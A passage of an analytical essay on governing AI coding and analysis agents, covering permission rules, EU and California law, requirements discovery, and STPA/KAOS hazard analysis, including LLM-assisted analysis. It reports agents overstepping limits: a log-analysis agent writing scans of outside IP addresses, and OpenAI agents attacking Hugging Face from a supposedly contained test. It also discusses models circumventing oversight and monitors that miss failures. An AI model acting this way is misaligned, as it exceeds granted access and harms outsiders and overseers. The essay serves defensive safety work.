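We do not know whether any of this is happening at a real developer. People who did the work took part in the Danish analysis, whereas Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how the work should be done. They also had to override FRAM's assumption that machines vary little, because an agent's output varies about as much as a person's. The patterns are plausible, and some are easy to measure. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, the time from alert to intervention, and the volume of agents' code relative to reviewers' capacity.

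### Rules for changing the rules

These findings suggest that a permission specification for an organisation should cover its own revision. The following rules are an illustration and do not come from the study:

1. Every allowlist, sandbox configuration and access policy has one named owner.
2. Anyone on duty may tighten a permission at once. Loosening one takes the owner and a second person who does not need the access.
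3. Every exception expires after 30 days unless the owner renews it.
4. A new model starts with the narrowest permissions, and gets its predecessor's only after somebody has tested the safeguards against it.

The organisation has failed if an exception is still in force after its expiry date, a model is running under safeguards that nobody has tested with it, or a serious alert has gone an hour without a decision. Ordinary software can check all three conditions. It can't detect whether the owner considered a renewal or just clicked through a list, so the number of renewals is worth tracking too.

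The second rule makes permissions easier to tighten than to loosen because an unnecessary restriction usually wastes some working time, which the company can measure, while an unnecessary permission may do no harm for a year and then do a great deal.

### What the law requires

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system for high-risk AI systems, but the duty does not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, as the National Law Review reports. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists mandatory risk management systems among the postponed duties. An agent that writes code inside an AI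 company does not obviously belong to any of these categories, so Article 9 may never cover it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls on the developers who sign it to model systemic risks, including loss of control. However, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* lists who should do the modelling and who should audit it as open questions for policymakers.

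California's SB 53 deals with internal use directly. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a framework must cover how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also cover the governance practices that ensure the developer follows these processes. Developers must report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

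SB 53 lets the developer choose the analysis method. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification". Adding one command to an allowlist would probably not count, so an agent's permissions could change a lot between annual reviews, one small addition at a time, without the developer having to publish anything.

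Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators ask for regular operational figures as well as descriptions of the safeguards. Since some figures could help an attacker, the public would see summaries, and an auditor would see the full data in confidence.

### Noticing and correcting as an organisation

The sixth assumption is that people and monitors notice errors and correct them in time. At PocketOS, this depended on one founder. In a large company, it depends on a chain of people. Someone has to see the warning, and someone with the authority to act on it has to decide before the harm occurs. Even if all the staff are attentive, the company can still fail because the warning goes to someone who cannot stop the agent.

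The company must also notice when it gets worse at detecting problems, which is harder because a monitor that misses more produces fewer alerts. A month with few alerts could mean that the agents are behaving well or that the monitor can no longer interpret their behavior. Forty small exceptions spread over a year are also much less visible than a sudden change, such as London's control room losing its paper copies in a single day.

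Unlike an individual, an organisation can at least test the assumption by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous change, as Anthropic did with its testers, and measuring how long it takes someone to stop the agent and reverse the change. It could repeat the exercise after every model upgrade and compare the times. The clock should run until the agent has stopped, not just until an alert reaches a person, as it did at OpenAI on 27 June.

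## How development teams find agent requirements

Carlucci and colleagues studied documents about how a company should control its agents. In *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents how they decide on the agents' requirements. These developers commonly built a first version, watched what it did, and then revised the requirements. This is nearly the reverse of obstacle analysis, which looks for failures before anything runs.

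### Scope, build, evaluate, discover

The study is based on 60- to 90-minute interviews with 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States. Of these, 26 were software developers, and 19 worked for consultancies or other firms with outside clients. The researchers used a form of grounded theory, which builds a theory from interviews instead of testing an existing one. They labelled the transcripts line by line, compared the labels, and recruited more people who might fill the gaps. They judged the theory complete when the last 11 interviews had added nothing new, and six participants reviewed and confirmed it.

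The theory describes a loop with four phases:

1. **Scope.** The team starts from a client's vague need and decides which parts call for an agent and which ordinary software can handle. The result is often a quick prototype rather than a document.
2. **Build.** The team chooses a model and tools and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any task.
3. **Evaluate.** The same request can produce different answers, so the team runs the agent repeatedly on test cases. The client then decides whether the results are good enough.
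4. **Discover.** Failures reveal requirements that nobody had written down. The team turns them into test criteria and starts again.

For example, one participant's team reviewed failed cases and found that the agent sounded confident without grounds. The team added a requirement against this, and the product manager delayed the release.

The system prompt is often the only requirements document. Participants disagreed about whether writing it is a requirements decision or a technical tweak. A reviewer can compare conventional software with its specification, but here the prompt serves as both. If somebody deletes "never contact outside systems" while improving the agent's tone, there may be no other record that anyone wanted that rule. Cannavale and colleagues recommend keeping old versions of prompts and recording which requirement each part comes from.

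Not every team needed the loop. One participant's team wrote a simple specification at the start of a small project with a clear scope, and it turned out to be "pretty spot on". Another participant described building a series of prototypes rather than repeatedly revising one agent.

The researchers recruited through their own contacts, referrals and a LinkedIn post, so the sample can't show what share of all teams work this way. They relied on what participants told them, without examining prompts or test results, and participants may remember a project as more orderly than it was. Cannavale and colleagues expect the theory to fit less well in regulated or safety-critical work, where hazard analysis is most established. They did not measure how often the resulting agents failed, so the study provides no evidence of how well the teams' practices work.

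### A prohibition that came after the failure

One participant's team had an agent for analysing system logs. The agent took its "analyst" persona too literally and began writing scripts to scan IP addresses outside the company. If such a script had run, the owners of those addresses could reasonably have taken the scan for the start of an attack. The participant proposed a "hard rewrite" of the agent's system prompt.

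The missing rule is a simple Avoid goal. For every system $s$,

$$\neg \mathit{Internal}(s) \Rightarrow \neg \mathit{Connects}(\mathit{agent}, s)$$

An analyst could have written the rule against connecting to other people's addresses beforehand, even though probably nobody would have guessed that the word "analyst" would lead to network scans. The agent could write scripts, and scripts can open network connections unless something prevents them. An analyst using STPA would ask when opening a connection is unsafe, and one obvious answer is when the address belongs to someone else. A firewall can enforce the rule, whereas a rewritten prompt still relies on the model to follow it. If all the logs are internal, the firewall won't block anything the agent needs.

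The evaluation phase might also have missed the problem, because the client decides whether the agent is good enough, and the owners of the scanned addresses, who are not clients, have no say. STPA would account for them from the start if the analyst counts harm to outsiders as a loss.

### When a team can wait for the failure

Learning from failures is often sensible. It costs less than analysing every possibility, and it finds problems that no analyst would have imagined. But at least one failure has to happen first, so the method suits only failures that the people affected can afford. How much the failure harms them and whether anyone can undo it suggest four approaches:

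| | Little harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can undo it** | Wait for complaints (replies in the wrong tone) | Provoke it in a closed test (a wrong change to a customer's account) |
| **Nobody can undo it** | Review a sample of real cases (a clumsy email to a client) | Analyse first, and enforce the rule outside the model (deleting the only copy of a database) |

Being able to undo a failure helps only if somebody notices it in time. A wrong tone is visible in every reply, but a wrong account balance may go unnoticed for months, and if it does, it should count as irreversible.

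Short tests tend to miss rare failures, so a team that relies on them to discover its requirements will find the frequent failures first, and these are not necessarily the worst. A closed test also has to keep agents from reaching outside systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to contain them.

### Do goal-oriented methods fit such agents?

Cannavale and colleagues doubt that the older methods can do the analysis that should come first. They say KAOS and a related method, Tropos, assume rational agents whose reasoning an engineer has written by hand. *4D-ARE* raises three more detailed objections to goal-oriented methods. These methods assume that agents behave consistently. They treat obstacles as exceptions, although language-model agents need prohibitions as primary constraints. They also produce specifications for code, while these agents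 need prompts.

Agents in KAOS can be people, since van Lamsweerde and Letier assign requirements to "humans, devices, and software". Much of their obstacle tree for the London ambulance service concerns crews who forget to press a button or take the wrong vehicle. Crews don't behave consistently, and KAOS analysts deal with that by looking for obstacles to the requirements they assign to crews.

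The second part is even weaker, because Avoid is one of the four basic goal patterns in KAOS. *4D-ARE* illustrates its method with an agent that explains to bank managers why their staff miss sales targets. One rule is that the agent must never make recommendations about employment, promotion or pay. An analyst could write this rule as an Avoid goal without changing KAOS.

*4D-ARE* also converts obstacles into "must not do" rules, which leaves out most ways of resolving them. Suppose the bank's records of customer visits arrive a month late, so the agent attributes poor sales to a lack of visits, even though the visits took place. The bank needs faster records, or a goal that requires the agent to state how old its data are. A rule against inventing data would not help, because the agent did not invent any.

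According to van Lamsweerde and Letier, KAOS produces "specifications of services and constraints" and an assignment of responsibilities, rather than code. When the responsible component is a person, somebody turns the specification into work instructions. A prompt is also a kind of instruction, so nothing in KAOS rules out turning a specification into a prompt.

The objection still applies to the step after a requirement is assigned. A programmer can write code that meets the requirement and explain why it does, but nobody can derive a prompt from a requirement in this way. *4D-ARE* itself warns that the same specification may behave differently on different models, so each prompt needs testing on the model that will use it. KAOS analysts can still find the requirement and look for obstacles to it, but for a language model they also have to specify how often the requirement must hold and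 which test would show that it does.

### What 4D-ARE shows for its own method

In *4D-ARE*, analysts interview experts about four kinds of cause: results, day-to-day processes, supporting resources and long-term conditions. They link these causes into chains, add data sources and prohibitions, and compile everything into a system prompt.

The main test used 20 questions written by the researchers. On average, an agent with the compiled prompt covered 3.8 of the four kinds of cause, compared with 1.2 for an agent with general instructions. Prohibited statements, such as advice on personnel, fell from 2.1 to 0.1 per answer. One rater did all the counting, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

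The design of both comparisons favours the method. One uses the method's own four categories of cause, and the other tests against an agent that had been told only to help managers understand performance, not which topics were off limits. The second result shows that a model follows rules better when it is given them, but it can't show that the method finds the right rules. Even with the rules, the agent averaged 0.1 violations per answer, or about two in 20 answers. A bank that wants to rule out advice on dismissals would also need a check outside the model.

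### Language models as analysts

Analysing first takes time. A system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions, one of each type for every action, and 320 loss scenarios if each of those can have four kinds of cause. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested whether a language model could write them. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of the controls for an aircraft's wheel brakes, taken from Leveson and Thomas's handbook, along with losses, hazards and examples. People familiar with STPA then judged the output:

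| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 (78%) | 6 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

Two earlier studies, according to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, had found that only about half of such output or less was correct.

The 98% overstates how many of the scenarios were useful for the aircraft. The list of hazards in the prompt included some from the handbook's other examples, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned these hazards, and the judges marked all 22 correct and useful. One states that a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data, which may be true but is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. If the 22 don't count, at most 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) were useful for the aircraft. None of the five scenarios printed in the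 paper mentions the brakes. The unsafe control actions stayed closer to the subject, probably because each had to use a command from the diagram.

Neither percentage measures what the model left out. Raeisdanaei and colleagues measured this in a smaller task, in which the model had to decide which hazards could lead to which losses. They compared its answers for 75 pairs with the handbook's and calculated precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of all correct answers that the model gives. Recall was 100% for all five systems, and precision ranged from 50% to 100%.

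Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the handbook. For instance, the handbook did not link a bystander's unnecessary exposure to radiation with physical injury. A model that can reveal an omission by the method's own creators is useful as a second check. However, the handbook is public and may have been in GPT-4o's training data, so the model might do worse on a new system.

### A tool that analyses itself

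Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, use ordinary code to organise more of the work. A model proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and control actions. The code then creates an entry for each combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a type, but if it overlooks a controller, the code creates no entries for that controller and the finished table still looks complete.

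The researchers, who include Cody Fleming, the developer of STECA, also applied STPA to the tool itself. This "meta-STPA" found hazards such as a report that goes out although its checks have failed, and a system description containing text that manipulates the analysis. They derived eight principles for governing the tool and combined them with 21 for the content of an analysis. Then they had models analyse the tool and counted how many of these principles appeared in the results:

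| Models | Content principles (of 21) | Governance principles (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

The prompts in these runs listed all 29 principles, so "recovering" them is less remarkable than it sounds, but the models did not simply copy the list. Over three repetitions, the weaker pair produced an average of 3.0 governance principles with the full list in its prompt and 4.7 without it. Analyses of an emergency brake, run with the same list, contained almost no governance principles, so whether they appear depends on the system under analysis.

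A keyword search decided whether a principle was present, so a sentence could count because it used the right words in a poor argument. As a cross-check, GPT-4o judged the weaker pair's analyses as well. Tetteh and colleagues compared the two sets of judgements using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The value is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It was 0.39 for the keyword search and GPT-4o over 270 judgements. No safety engineers scored the analyses, and Tetteh and colleagues call such scoring the most important validation still missing. They also report that stronger instructions steadily increased the number of governance principles in an earlier test, but not when they repeated it with fixed settings.

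For three ordinary hardware systems, including an infusion pump, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, while GPT-4o listed 45. A longer list is not necessarily better, but a company that uses only one model will not see what another would have added. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Teams can use models for drafts and suggestions, but they have no basis for treating a generated list as complete until someone compares model output with an independent list of real hazards.

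### How much human analysts differ

Requirements also vary with the people who write them. In *Teaching Requirements Engineering for AI*, Batista, Lima and Conte (2024) taught KAOS to 34 software engineering students and gave them about 100 minutes to write requirements for the same AI system. Thirty applied the method correctly or with minor mistakes. All 30 stated what users expected from the system, but only 20% of them identified all its potential users. About 53% named possible sources of error, and 40% planned what should happen when a user rejects a prediction. Several students did not know when to stop breaking goals down.

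The students were beginners working alone, and the study compared their work with a checklist rather than with each other's. It still suggests that a correctly drawn goal tree can omit a lot, particularly about failure. If three such students worked separately and pooled their results, the chance that at least one had planned for rejected predictions would be about 78% ($1 - 0.6^3$), assuming their omissions were independent. The real chance is probably lower, because students who attended the same lectures are likely to omit the same things.

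*4D-ARE* compares two analysts who separately modelled the causes of one missed target. Their models had the same main causes and shared 80% of the secondary ones. But the comparison covers only one question, and both analysts belonged to the same team.

Such percentages also depend on what counts as the same item. Tetteh and colleagues' tool at first reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. The researchers switched to counting shared words, but comparing items by meaning still found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. Anyone measuring agreement between human analysts would face the same problem.

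### Listing what can go wrong in an open-ended task

The second assumption was that analysts know the domain well enough to list what can go wrong. For the trained brake, they could list the kinds of wrong output but not the inputs that would cause them. An agent with an open-ended task is harder to analyze because its outputs vary as well. Nobody can list everything a log-analysis agent might do, and the list would still be incomplete after a second analyst, human or model, added to it.

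Analysts can identify many more hazards by listing what an agent can affect than by trying to predict what it will do. If a mail agent has four tools, for reading, sending, moving and deleting messages, analysts can check each one. A command-line tool can do almost anything, so the list has to cover what its commands can reach, such as files, stored passwords and networks. Analysts can forbid each entry until the task requires it. They then don't have to foresee why an agent would scan a stranger's network, as long as they list its network connection.

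The assumption fails when an agent does harm through permitted actions. The log-analysis agent has to write reports, and no list of resources shows in advance that it will blame an outage on the wrong server. A team will probably learn about such errors from use. That is acceptable if a person checks each report before anyone restarts a server, but if the agent restarts servers by itself, the team needs to do the analysis before using it.
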